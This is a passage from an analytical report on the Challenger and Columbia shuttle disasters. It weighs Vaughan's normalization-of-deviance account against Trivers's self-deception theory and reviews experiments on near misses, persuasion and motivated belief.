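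Engineers at NASA and its contractors had to meet the schedule, follow a great many procedures and support every recommendation with numerical data. They had data to support the view that the joint was safe. Getting data that might show it was unsafe would have required interrupting the schedule for tests, and they could not justify an interruption without such data. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that NASA did stop flying to repair obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The O-ring problem, however, was ambiguous, and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

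People put the schedule first without being ordered to. Engineers learn in their training to expect tight budgets and to compromise between cost and safety. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". This makes it a little more likely that habit, rather than concealment, explains why Mulloy discussed the parachutes but not the seals in his telephone call on the eve of the launch.

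The third layer, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's division of labour and hierarchy unintentionally hide the seriousness of a problem. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the doubts and contradictory data. The safety staff depended on the rest of the agency for money and authority, and an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally. Neither was likely to learn of a problem unless the engineers had already decided that it was serious.

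Vaughan insists that "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy" explains why nobody intervened. Everyone knew about the recurring damage, she argues, but they had learned to regard it as safe. Her explanation fits the briefing of August 1985, when NASA headquarters heard about the damage in detail and let the flights continue. It fits the night before the launch less well. The two managers who telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, left out Thiokol's objections, so he had no chance to misread them.

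### The last night as one more round

Vaughan had expected to find that the teleconference was a mistake, but was surprised to find the same three layers in it. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before fuelling began at half past midnight and avoid the cost of draining the tank. In the rush they divided up the charts, and some people wrote the final recommendation without having seen the data. The charts included the awkward results from 30°F and 75°F, and Thiokol had previously used some of the charts to argue for launching. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers.

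While Thiokol conferred in private, people in Alabama and Florida assumed that the launch was off. Marshall's most senior decision-maker was listing the people he would have to call to stop it, which makes it hard to believe that Marshall's managers were determined to launch regardless of the risk. The engineers in Utah never learned that the other sites expected a cancellation, and when the call resumed, those sites did not learn that the engineers still objected.

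In Vaughan's view, everyone applied the usual rules to a situation they weren't designed for. The launch was the coldest yet, and engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of the flight. Their argument was weak, so it failed under the usual hard questioning. She concedes that engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, and thinks that a less adversarial discussion might have ended differently.

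### Vaughan and Trivers compared

Trivers and Vaughan would expect to find different things in NASA's records.

| | Trivers | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew? | Engineers knew of the danger, but the leaders did not | Everyone knew of the damage and had come to think it acceptable |
| Did anyone suppress information? | Yes, so that the leaders could speak with conviction | Not deliberately; the structure hid how serious the problem was |
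| Did anyone break the rules? | Not necessarily, but safety staff reasoned backwards from the desired answer | No, and following the rules made people feel safe |
| What would prevent a repeat? | Ending the need to oversell the shuttle to outsiders | Matching goals to resources, and making safety staff independent and warnings clearer |

For the period up to about mid-1985, the record favours Vaughan's account of who knew of the danger. Engineers would hardly have kept recommending flights if they had understood the danger all along. Their agreement with the managers also fits Bénabou's model of contagious denial better than Trivers's theory.

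The engineers became more worried in the second half of 1985. That July, Boisjoly wrote to a vice president warning of a "catastrophe." Vaughan plays down the warning because the word was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. Familiarity with the term may explain why Boisjoly's readers were not alarmed, but he would not have needed to write to a vice president merely to repeat a classification everyone already knew.

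Vaughan's case against misconduct depends on whether managers followed the rules, but the answer doesn't distinguish between the two theories. Managers can follow every procedure and still judge unwelcome evidence too harshly.

The two explanations imply similar remedies because both begin with the promises that NASA made to Congress. Trivers thinks the agency had to believe its promises to repeat them convincingly. Vaughan thinks the promises became budgets and deadlines, which then shaped what engineers regarded as normal. Either way, replacing a few managers would achieve little. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan also uses Challenger to question the law's reliance on punishment. The threat of punishment deters only people who weigh the consequences of an offence, and the booster managers did not think they were committing one. In 1996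 she predicted another accident, and NASA lost Columbia in 2003. But Trivers could have made the same prediction, since NASA still had to win its budget from Congress.

### Can both be right?

The four questions give different results for different levels of NASA.

The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters from 1981 to 1985 received warnings, but most were ambiguous. Production pressure gave them a motive to dismiss the warnings. Yet they analysed the damage at length, and the engineers, whose job was safety, reached the same conclusions as the managers. Vaughan reports that religious staff prayed before launches and that everyone's stomach tightened as the countdown ended. Their fear was of the shuttle as a whole, and it does not show that they secretly expected the O-rings to fail. Normalization explains most of this record without self-deception. The exception is their treatment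 of the nozzle failure, where a wish to keep flying may have helped them find a reason to continue.

The evidence of a double standard is stronger for the teleconference. Vaughan says that NASA's technical culture demanded numbers for every recommendation. But Thiokol's managers had no new data when they reversed theirs, and Marshall accepted the second recommendation after attacking the first. People may demand less evidence for what they already believe, whether or not they want to believe it, and the transcripts can't rule out that possibility. But Marshall also wanted to hear the new recommendation, so self-deception remains the more likely explanation.

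Trivers's theory fits best at the top of the agency, where officials had outsiders to persuade. Vaughan writes that top administrators had a "can-do" hubris that was out of touch with the risks, and that they put civilians on shuttle flights to influence public impressions of safety. In 1984 NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned them that the shuttle was not really operational, but they dismissed the warning and carried on as if it were. The record does not show whether they believed their own publicity. If they did, they were deceiving themselves much as Trivers describes; otherwise, they were exaggerating on purpose.

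Self-deception and the normalization of deviance can therefore both have occurred at NASA. Leaders who believed too much in the shuttle, or pretended to, could set a schedule under which honest engineers gradually lowered their standards. The two theories compete only when they are used to explain the same people's beliefs. If the booster group would have accepted the erosion even with nothing to gain from flying, then self-deception does not help explain what the group did.

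### Culture or power

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex technologies, objected that Vaughan attributes to culture what she should attribute to power. On this view, the engineers lost the argument because their managers and their customer could overrule them, and shared beliefs had little to do with it. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, make a similar complaint about safety research in general. They quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns that blaming culture for disasters hides the different interests and power relations inside organizations and often places responsibility on low-level workers.

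Silbey's second point does not apply to Vaughan, who complains that the commission blamed middle managers and let the people who set NASA's goals and budgets escape attention. Vaughan also says that hierarchy had a devastating effect on the teleconference. Still, power explains the teleconference more simply than culture does. Four managers excluded the engineers from the decision, and the company depended on the customer that was questioning its advice. Power is a less useful explanation for the preceding years, when the engineers themselves were recommending the flights.

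Meiksins (1997), in a largely favourable review of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, points out that Vaughan had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where people may have worried more than their official recommendations suggest. He also thinks her argument that there was no wrongdoing relies too much on showing that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". One of her own quotations supports him. An engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Vaughan takes this as a sign of how engineers learn to accept authority, but he could equally have been worried and kept quiet.

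### Participants who remember pressure and concealment

Allan McDonald, who argued from Florida against the launch, stresses pressure and concealment in his account of the disaster. It is beyond dispute that Marshall's managers pressured Thiokol and that NASA did not tell the commission about the teleconference until the commission had found out for itself. But the officials may have hidden the argument because they feared how it would look after the disaster, so their silence does not prove that they expected it to happen.

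Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol. She reports that they corrected facts but that only Boisjoly contested her conclusions, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weak evidence for her conclusions, because they included managers whom the book cleared of wrongdoing. Boisjoly had less need of that defence because he had been the most vigorous opponent of the launch.

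In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) develops the same objection with considerable anger. Vaughan had written that the group was unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures its members belonged to. Allinson replies that people who could have waited for a warmer day had a choice and were responsible for it. He also rejects her explanation that the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual position. He argues that those who want to risk lives must always show that it is safe, because nobody can prove that a launch is certain to fail. He adds that nobody had told the astronauts about the O-rings.

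Allinson is right about the burden of proof, since Vaughan's explanation of why it shifted does not justify the shift. He is less reliable on the facts. He repeats the story that the engineers voted unanimously against launching, but they took no vote. He also accuses Vaughan of contradicting herself by calling the disaster a mistake while writing that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". The contradiction mostly disappears because the officials who cut the safety staff were not the managers who misjudged the joint.

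### What the term has come to cover

Vaughan's central discovery was that nobody at NASA had violated the safety protocols, yet "normalization of deviance" now often means that people have got used to breaking safety rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the accident's 40th anniversary, defines it as the process by which departures from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols", become ingrained. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for health-care staff, applies the term to a culture in which people minimized unwelcome test results, explained them away or "out-and-out dismissed" them. That is close to self-deception, but the engineers Vaughan studied spent years analysing the results.

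Vaughan bears some of the responsibility. In *NASA Revisited* (2006) she describes losing control of her ideas in the media, but she had already applied the concept very broadly herself. She suggested that it might explain how welfare agencies overlook abuse in foster families, how couples miss the signs that a relationship is ending, and how societies became more open about sex. She also called the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". An investigator cannot learn much about a particular accident from a concept that broad.

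One can defend the wider use because habits of rule-breaking may grow in the same way, with each uneventful shortcut making the next one easier. But the two cases call for different remedies. A technician who skips a required inspection because everyone else does knows that he is breaking a rule, and a stricter supervisor might stop him. A stricter supervisor at Marshall would have found no such violation, because the constraint had been recorded, the review completed and the waiver signed.

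## The Columbia accident as a second case in the same agency

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, very hot air got in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. NASA had known since the day after launch that something had hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces e-mails and meeting transcripts from the flight, whereas the Challenger investigators had to rely largely on what people remembered of a telephone call.

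### How foam became a maintenance problem

The tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F, and without foam insulation, ice would have formed on it and broken off during launch. NASA's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The heat shield of the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, therefore only had to withstand tiny impacts. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and foam probably made most of them.

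As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to regard the dents as something to repair between flights. NASA had two labels for a problem it was prepared to fly with. "Accepted risk" meant a known threat that managers were willing to tolerate, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. After a large piece of foam damaged Columbia's tiles in 1992, one NASA office labeled the problem an "accepted risk" and another labeled it "no safety-of-flight issue."

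Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the front attachment between the orbiter and the tank. The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights for which NASA had pictures good enough to tell, including Columbia's last. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the problem without correcting the cause of the foam loss. Nobody noticed two of the later losses until the Board had NASA review its old film.

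In October 2002, during a launch of Atlantis, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off the external tank's bipod ramp and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required the agency to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss that they knew of this way, but this time they only asked for a study. They later postponed the study's deadline until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

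At a readiness review that month, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to keep flying. He said that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. By the formula for a clean record, 112 flights put an upper limit of 2.6 percent on the chance of fatal foam damage per flight. But most of those flights were evidence about small pieces of foam. By the project's own count, only three had lost foam from the ramp, and three safe returns are compatible with a chance of fatal damage of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 percent, each time the ramp sheds a large piece.

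NASA's headquarters safety office also told the review that the ramps had a 99 percent chance of not shedding foam. It had counted only the 61 flights since the last foam loss it knew of, and had assumed that the right ramp, which had never visibly shed any, was as likely to do so as the left. The Board put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten and called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". Trivers had accused NASA's safety staff of reasoning this way in the period before Challenger. The record does not support him on Challenger, but the accusation fits here. At the same review, however, NASA's head of safety challenged the tank project's reasoning, and the managers agreed to call foam an accepted risk instead of no risk before approving the launch.

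In 1990, two outside analysts, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, and attributed some 40 percent of that risk to debris. So a person with no stake in the schedule could also have thought the danger from debris was small. But the 1990 study was about tiles, and the foam that doomed Columbia hit a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the harder material on the front edge of the wing.

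NASA's managers had a stake in the schedule. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had promised to finish the station's American core by 19 February 2004 to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. One worker told the Board of such pressure, "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does."

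### The requests for pictures

The photo analysts found the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit the orbiter so late in the ascent, and none of their cameras gave a clear view of the damage. The American military could photograph spacecraft in orbit, and over the next few days NASA and its contractors made three separate requests for the military's help.

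| Date | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale telephoned a military representative on 22 January, and Linda Ham stopped the effort the same morning |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager | Austin telephoned a military support office, and Ham's decision ended this effort too |
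| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, an engineer, e-mailed his superior, Paul Shack, on behalf of the team analysing the strike | Shack wrote back the next day that the orbiter's managers were not requesting outside pictures |

Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. When she learned of the calls to the military, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and nobody did. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and she later said publicly that she had not known they wanted any. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

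The engineers thought the withdrawal was a response to their own request. A contractor's manager had told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", a term most of the engineers could not define when the Board asked. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On 23 January Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the matter for him. He declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. She raised it anyway with a flight director, who made an inquiry and declared it "a dead issue". On 29 January officials at NASA headquarters discussed an offer of military pictures.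 William Readdy, the head of space flight, accepted it on condition that the work did not interfere with anything else, and the military never took the pictures.

### A damage model far outside its range

Boeing's engineers estimated the damage to the tiles with a mathematical model called Crater. They had calibrated it on debris of up to three cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the model makes the depth of the damage proportional to the thickness of the piece. That relationship had support for pieces up to two inches thick, but the engineers applied it to one six inches thick. The person who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California, who had just handed the job over to his office in Houston.

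The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this alarming result for two reasons. The model did not account for the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile, and it had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. The second reason assumed that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger.

They treated the wing's front edge in a similar way. A related model, calibrated on ice, predicted that debris would break through the panels if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam striking at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not break through even at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Today reported that a foam test after the accident left a gaping hole in a simulated wing. Board findings published by Spaceflight Now showed that the panels were much tougher than their specification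 required, so NASA's confidence in them had some basis.

The engineers held the alarming result to a stricter standard than the reassuring one, as people do when they deceive themselves. But they also kept asking for pictures that might have proved them wrong. They probably made an honest error under a deadline, with a tool that happened to be available.

### What the managers heard

The engineers presented their findings on the morning of 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. The engineers stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its test data, but they concluded their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. The Board thought their poorly constructed slides made the uncertainties seem smaller than they were.

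An hour later McCormack summarized the findings for Ham's team without showing the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" but that the analysis did not indicate that heat would burn through the structure. Ham repeatedly checked with him that the only consequence would be repairs after landing. She also asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" Nobody asked a technical question about the model, and the official minutes left out the discussion. The evening before, a flight director had told the crew the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it.

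As on the eve of the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who were worried. This time, however, the engineers did not advise against anything. On 27 January a manager asked several of them whether they agreed there was no danger, and they all said yes, although many still wanted pictures. Ham's team had refused a request for information rather than overruled a formal warning that the crew might die.

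### Did the managers avoid finding out?

At a meeting on 21 January, Ham had said of the strike that "there is not much we can do about it". Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert the managers relied on, believed nothing could be done about severe damage. If they were right, it was reasonable not to look for damage, because no one could have acted on what they found.

Let *p* be the probability that the strike had made re-entry fatal, and *r* the chance of saving the crew if NASA found out in time. The chance that clear pictures would save the crew is then *p* × *r*. With invented values of one in 100 for *p* and one in ten for *r*, that chance is one in 1,000, which seems well worth interrupting a few experiments. If *r* were zero, pictures could not help the crew however large *p* was.

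The managers assumed that *r* was close to zero without working it out. The Board disagreed and described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home safely. NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a launch about a month later. Success was far from certain, and the engineers had found no re-entry path that would much reduce the heating near the strike. But any rescue or repair would have taken time to prepare, so the delay in looking for damage made success less likely.

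Some of the managers' conduct suggests strategic ignorance. A confirmed hole in the wing would have forced NASA into an emergency and disrupted the station schedule. Managers said that nothing could be done, that earlier pictures had been poor, and that turning the orbiter would interrupt experiments. Yet the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know the military's imaging capabilities. When debris struck Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the tiles by camera the day after launch. Columbia lacked the robotic arm that made this easy on Atlantis, but NASA evidently did not regard inspection as pointless in general.

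Other evidence counts against it. Readdy accepted the military's offer, though only at low priority. Someone who feared the answer would have had reason to refuse. After stopping the request for pictures, Ham asked colleagues whether they could say that lost foam was too light ever to endanger an orbiter. It was a leading question, but she did not have to ask it. Austin replied "NO" and explained that foam damage could lead to the loss of part of the structure. Ham also wanted film from the flight rushed to the analysts after landing. That film could have delayed the next launch, so she would have had little reason to hurry if she had been protecting the schedule from bad news.

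An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by finding out whether anyone had asked what NASA would do about a hole in the wing. A manager who had asked and concluded that a rescue was hopeless would have been making an ordinary judgment. A private remark about not wanting to know, or a refusal of pictures that would have taken no money or effort to get, would point to strategic ignorance. The record contains none of this evidence. It best fits the explanation that managers already believed foam was harmless and so never tested their assumption that nothing could be done.

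That belief may itself have been self-deception. Ham had attended the October review without questioning the argument for flying. On 21 January, with the next launch in mind, she reread the argument and wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." Three days later she relied on much the same reasoning, taking comfort from past flights, though by then she also had the engineers' analysis. Still, she saw the argument's weakness when it threatened a future launch but did not apply the same criticism to the flight already in orbit.

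The managers probably did not know the wing was broken. A few days after the accident, Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle programme, held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and dismissed it as a probable cause. Vaughan quotes him as saying, "We were comfortable with it." He had an interest in saying so, but the remark matches what he and his colleagues had written to one another privately.

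### Why the reforms after Challenger did not prevent a repeat

The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. The agency set up an office at headquarters, but the safety staff at each space centre continued to report to that centre's director. Vaughan points out that their funding also came from the activities they were supposed to check. During Columbia's flight, a safety manager at headquarters asked the agency's head of safety about military pictures of the shuttle, and the head of safety deferred to the shuttle's managers.

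NASA did carry out other reforms. It began recording all anomalies so that engineers could follow trends, and it brought astronauts into management. Money for safety increased at first, but then the White House and Congress cut the budget. NASA reduced its safety staff again and left more of the work to contractors, and its analysis of trends deteriorated. Vaughan notes that the Rogers Commission's recommendations had not covered such outside decisions. Many people at NASA believed that so many changes had made it a different agency. She acknowledges that the reforms may have prevented accidents that we can't see in hindsight. NASA flew 87 missions safely between the two disasters.

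### Trivers's reading and an older case of not counting

In *The Folly of Fools*, Trivers also blames self-deception for the loss of Columbia. According to Discover's *Lying to Yourself Helps You Lie to Others*, he argues that NASA's leaders persuaded themselves to ignore warnings from scientists deep within the agency. The gap between worried engineers and calm managers fits this account, and so does the station schedule, which NASA had adopted to impress outsiders. But the warnings that reached the managers were much weaker than the engineers' own worries, partly because the engineers themselves concluded that the flight was safe. There is also no sign that the managers needed to believe the foam was harmless to convince Congress of anything that January.

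*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019), by a NASA engineer, traces the problem to an earlier attempt to manage public opinion. It describes an estimate by Apollo's planners that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the moon. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped calculating them. The agency then designed the shuttle without a formal risk analysis, placing a fragile orbiter beside the fuel tank and giving the crew no means of escape.

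NASA's decision to stop risk analysis is a clearer case of strategic ignorance than anything during Columbia's flight, and it had the kind of audience that Trivers's theory requires. But it undermines his contrast between the honest NASA of the 1960s and the deceptive one that followed. Jones considers the decision the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters, but this is hard to show. NASA resumed risk analysis after Challenger and still lost Columbia, although by then it could no longer easily change the shuttle's design.

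### Vaughan's part in the investigation

The Board adopted Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to explain why NASA kept flying with foam losses, and gave a whole chapter to the parallels with Challenger. Vaughan was a researcher and writer on the Board's staff and largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the Board's endorsement is not independent confirmation of her theory. The underlying documents are independent of her earlier work, however, and the history of the foam follows the sequence she had described for the O-rings.

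Vaughan's account fits the last few months before the Columbia accident less well. She had argued that NASA's staff followed the rules before Challenger, but in October 2002 managers broke with their own practice by refusing to classify the foam loss as an anomaly. During the flight, the Mission Management Team met on only five days, although NASA's rules required daily meetings. The Board also found that decisions had passed through an informal chain of command outside the rules. Vaughan names this as the one organizational cause that did not apply to Challenger.

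## Experiments on near misses, bad news and motivated belief

The managers of Columbia's last flight were under schedule pressure, reassured by a long run of safe landings, and advised by engineers who did not press their doubts. Investigators cannot fully separate these influences because they cannot rerun the flight with only one changed. Experiments can separate such influences better by giving only half the volunteers a near miss, an audience, or a reason to prefer one answer. Most of the volunteers have been students with little at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that an influence exists than of how strong it was at NASA.

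### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked what people learn from events in which chance averted a failure. In one experiment, people judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project, who took the same shortcuts in every version of the story. The mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss that the craft survived by luck. People rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and worse after the failure.

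In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They argue that a near miss makes people feel safer even when the statistical risk they calculate stays the same.

An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a spacecraft part is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound part malfunctions on one launch in ten, and a flawed part on five in ten. Each malfunction has a one-in-two chance of destroying the craft. After one launch, a careful observer would estimate the danger of the next launch as follows.

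| What the observer knows | Chance that the part is flawed | Chance of losing the next craft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 15% |
| The part worked | 36% | 12% |
| The part malfunctioned and the craft survived | 83% | 22% |
| The part malfunctioned and the craft was lost | 83% | 22% |
| The craft came back, with no further details | 44% | 14% |

A near miss is as bad a sign about the part as a loss, since only luck determines which one happens. Someone who records the near miss only as a safe return will lower their estimate of the risk from 15 percent to 14 percent, when it should rise to 22 percent.

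Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that whether people make this mistake depends on how they interpret the near miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The experiments used hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and the pattern held among people with varying real experience of the hazard.

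Marshall's managers could have interpreted the nozzle joint's failure in April 1985, when only the secondary ring saved the flight, as a sign of safety or of danger. But the volunteers in the near-miss experiments had no contract or schedule to protect. If people with nothing to gain still feel safer after a lucky escape, managers can too, without deceiving themselves. The experiments therefore support Vaughan's account of how a safe return makes damage seem normal, but are not evidence for self-deception.

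### Expecting to persuade someone

Trivers's theory requires an audience. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether an audience changes what people privately believe. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group of four. An accurate estimate improved their odds of winning another €3, and nobody else in the experiment would see it.

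Two people in each group of four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 percent. Those who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8 percent, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0. Expecting to persuade someone thus increased average overconfidence by about half, from 7.8 percentage points to 12. But the result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it failed if one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group was left out. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, with averages of 60.8 percent for those who expected to persuade someone and 54.4 for those who did not.

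This is close to a test that could separate Trivers's theory from Bénabou's by varying the audience while keeping the person's own stake the same. The stake did change a little, because people who expected an interview could also look forward to winning €15, and a hopeful belief might have made the wait more pleasant. In the follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for this motive and for a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found no sign of either. They found some evidence that people became confident because confidence would persuade. But few people would dread losing €15, so the experiment gave Bénabou's kind of denial little opportunity to appear.

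The next stage tested whether confidence persuades other people. The computer first gave each contestant a hint about their result, but the hint was misleading one time in four. As a result, some contestants became more confident than others who had done equally well, purely by chance. Each contestant then sat opposite the interviewers and said one sentence, stating how likely they thought they were to have scored in the top two. For each percentage point that the hint added to a contestant's private confidence, the interviewers' estimate of that contestant rose by about a third of a point.

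Among contestants who stated the same number, private confidence still helped, which suggests that something in the face, voice or manner conveyed it. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence for Trivers's claim that a sincere person persuades better than a liar, but it is not conclusive because the contestants chose which number to state. The benefit was also small. If expecting an audience adds 4.2 points to a person's confidence, and each point raises the interviewer's evaluation by 0.32 points, self-deception raises that evaluation by about 1.3 points.

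Trivers's theory also implies that sincerity should matter more when the audience is good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, the interviewers took a three-minute course in detecting lies before they met the contestants. These interviewers did not respond to private confidence at all, which appears to contradict the theory. But the result is inconclusive, because by chance very few contestants in those sessions received a misleading hint, and the researchers could not separate confidence from ability.

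### Stopping the search early

People who want to persuade also seem to gather evidence selectively. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) measured how people with a persuasive task handled information and how persuasive they were. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people online watched videos of a fictional man called Mark, stopping whenever they wanted, and then wrote speeches about him. Some would earn a bonus for making him seem likeable and others for making him seem unlikeable.

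Writers who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the flattering videos came first. They then thought more highly of him, and other people found their speeches more convincing. Writers who had to criticize him showed the same pattern in reverse. Since they never saw the unwelcome videos, their behaviour resembles strategic ignorance more than self-deception as this report uses the terms. A manager who stops asking questions once the answers are good enough for a briefing would be doing much the same.

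Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) combined these steps in one experiment. Participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate how well they had done on a task. When they could find out more about their performance, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Soldà explains that the comparison group had the goal of being accurate, so the study compares two goals and does not measure how people behave when they have neither.

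Three studies have found that wanting to persuade others biases people's beliefs or their search for evidence, and that this bias helps them persuade. The studies are not fully independent of one another or of the theory, because von Hippel is an author of two and Trivers of one. Some other steps in Trivers's theory remain untested. The experimenters themselves rewarded successful persuasion, so they did not show that deception benefits the deceiver outside the laboratory, and a contestant whom an interviewer caught exaggerating lost only the prize. No one showed that participants unconsciously kept an accurate estimate, either. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that he finds the concept of self-deception misleading, because no part of the mind deliberately fools another. That objection applies to Gur and Sackeim's definition but not to Mele's.

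### Good news and bad news about oneself

The clearest sign of self-deception in an accident record is a stricter standard for unwelcome evidence than for welcome evidence. Experiments can test whether people apply this double standard when the experimenter controls the evidence. In a typical study, people estimate the chance that they did well on a test and then receive a signal of known accuracy. Someone who starts at 60 percent and receives a signal that is right three times in four should raise the estimate to 82 percent if the news is good and lower it to 33 percent if the news is bad. A person who raises it to 82 percent but lowers it only to 45 percent is discounting the bad news.

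The evidence that people respond more strongly to good news than to bad news is mixed. *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) lists three papers that found this asymmetry and six that either did not find it or found it when people had no reason to prefer either answer. Schwardmann and van der Weele's paper is among the six.

Cacault and Grieder (2015), in *We Are The Champions!*, did find that people gave more weight to good news than to bad, in a setting closer to an organization. They assigned people to groups at random and asked each person how well their group had done on an intelligence test, excluding that person's own score. People overrated their group, and the uneven weighting made them slow to correct themselves. These group members had no history together, and engineers who have spent years on the same vehicle might be more loyal.

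Oprea and Yuksel's experiment may explain why the other results disagree. Students in California solved ten puzzles, and in each session the top ten of the 20 students formed a high group and the rest a low group. Without knowing their group, the students used a slider to estimate their chance of being in the high group, and they could earn more by being accurate. Students in the low group put their chance at 59 percent on average.

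After 45 seconds, the 100 students in the main version of the experiment saw the slider of a partner from the same group. They moved their estimates towards a more optimistic partner's, but did not significantly change them if the partner was more pessimistic. In the low group, the more pessimistic partner's estimate rose by 17 percentage points on average, away from the truth. This drift did not appear among 60 students who could not see a partner, or among another 60 who could see one but whose group was drawn at random and so was unrelated to their intelligence.

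At 90 seconds, everyone saw a test result that had a 75 percent chance of being correct. The students now weighed good and bad results equally and correctly, and their average estimates moved back towards those of students who had never seen a partner. Oprea and Yuksel conclude that people probably deceive themselves about how reliable a source is. The students could not dispute the test's stated accuracy, but nobody had told them how accurate their partners were, so they could believe the partners they liked agreeing with.

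If this is right, motives can influence belief most when the quality of the evidence is uncertain, as it was for cold O-rings. Boisjoly had photographs of soot but no figure for how well they predicted a leak, so his managers had to decide for themselves how much to trust him.

### Whether talking helps

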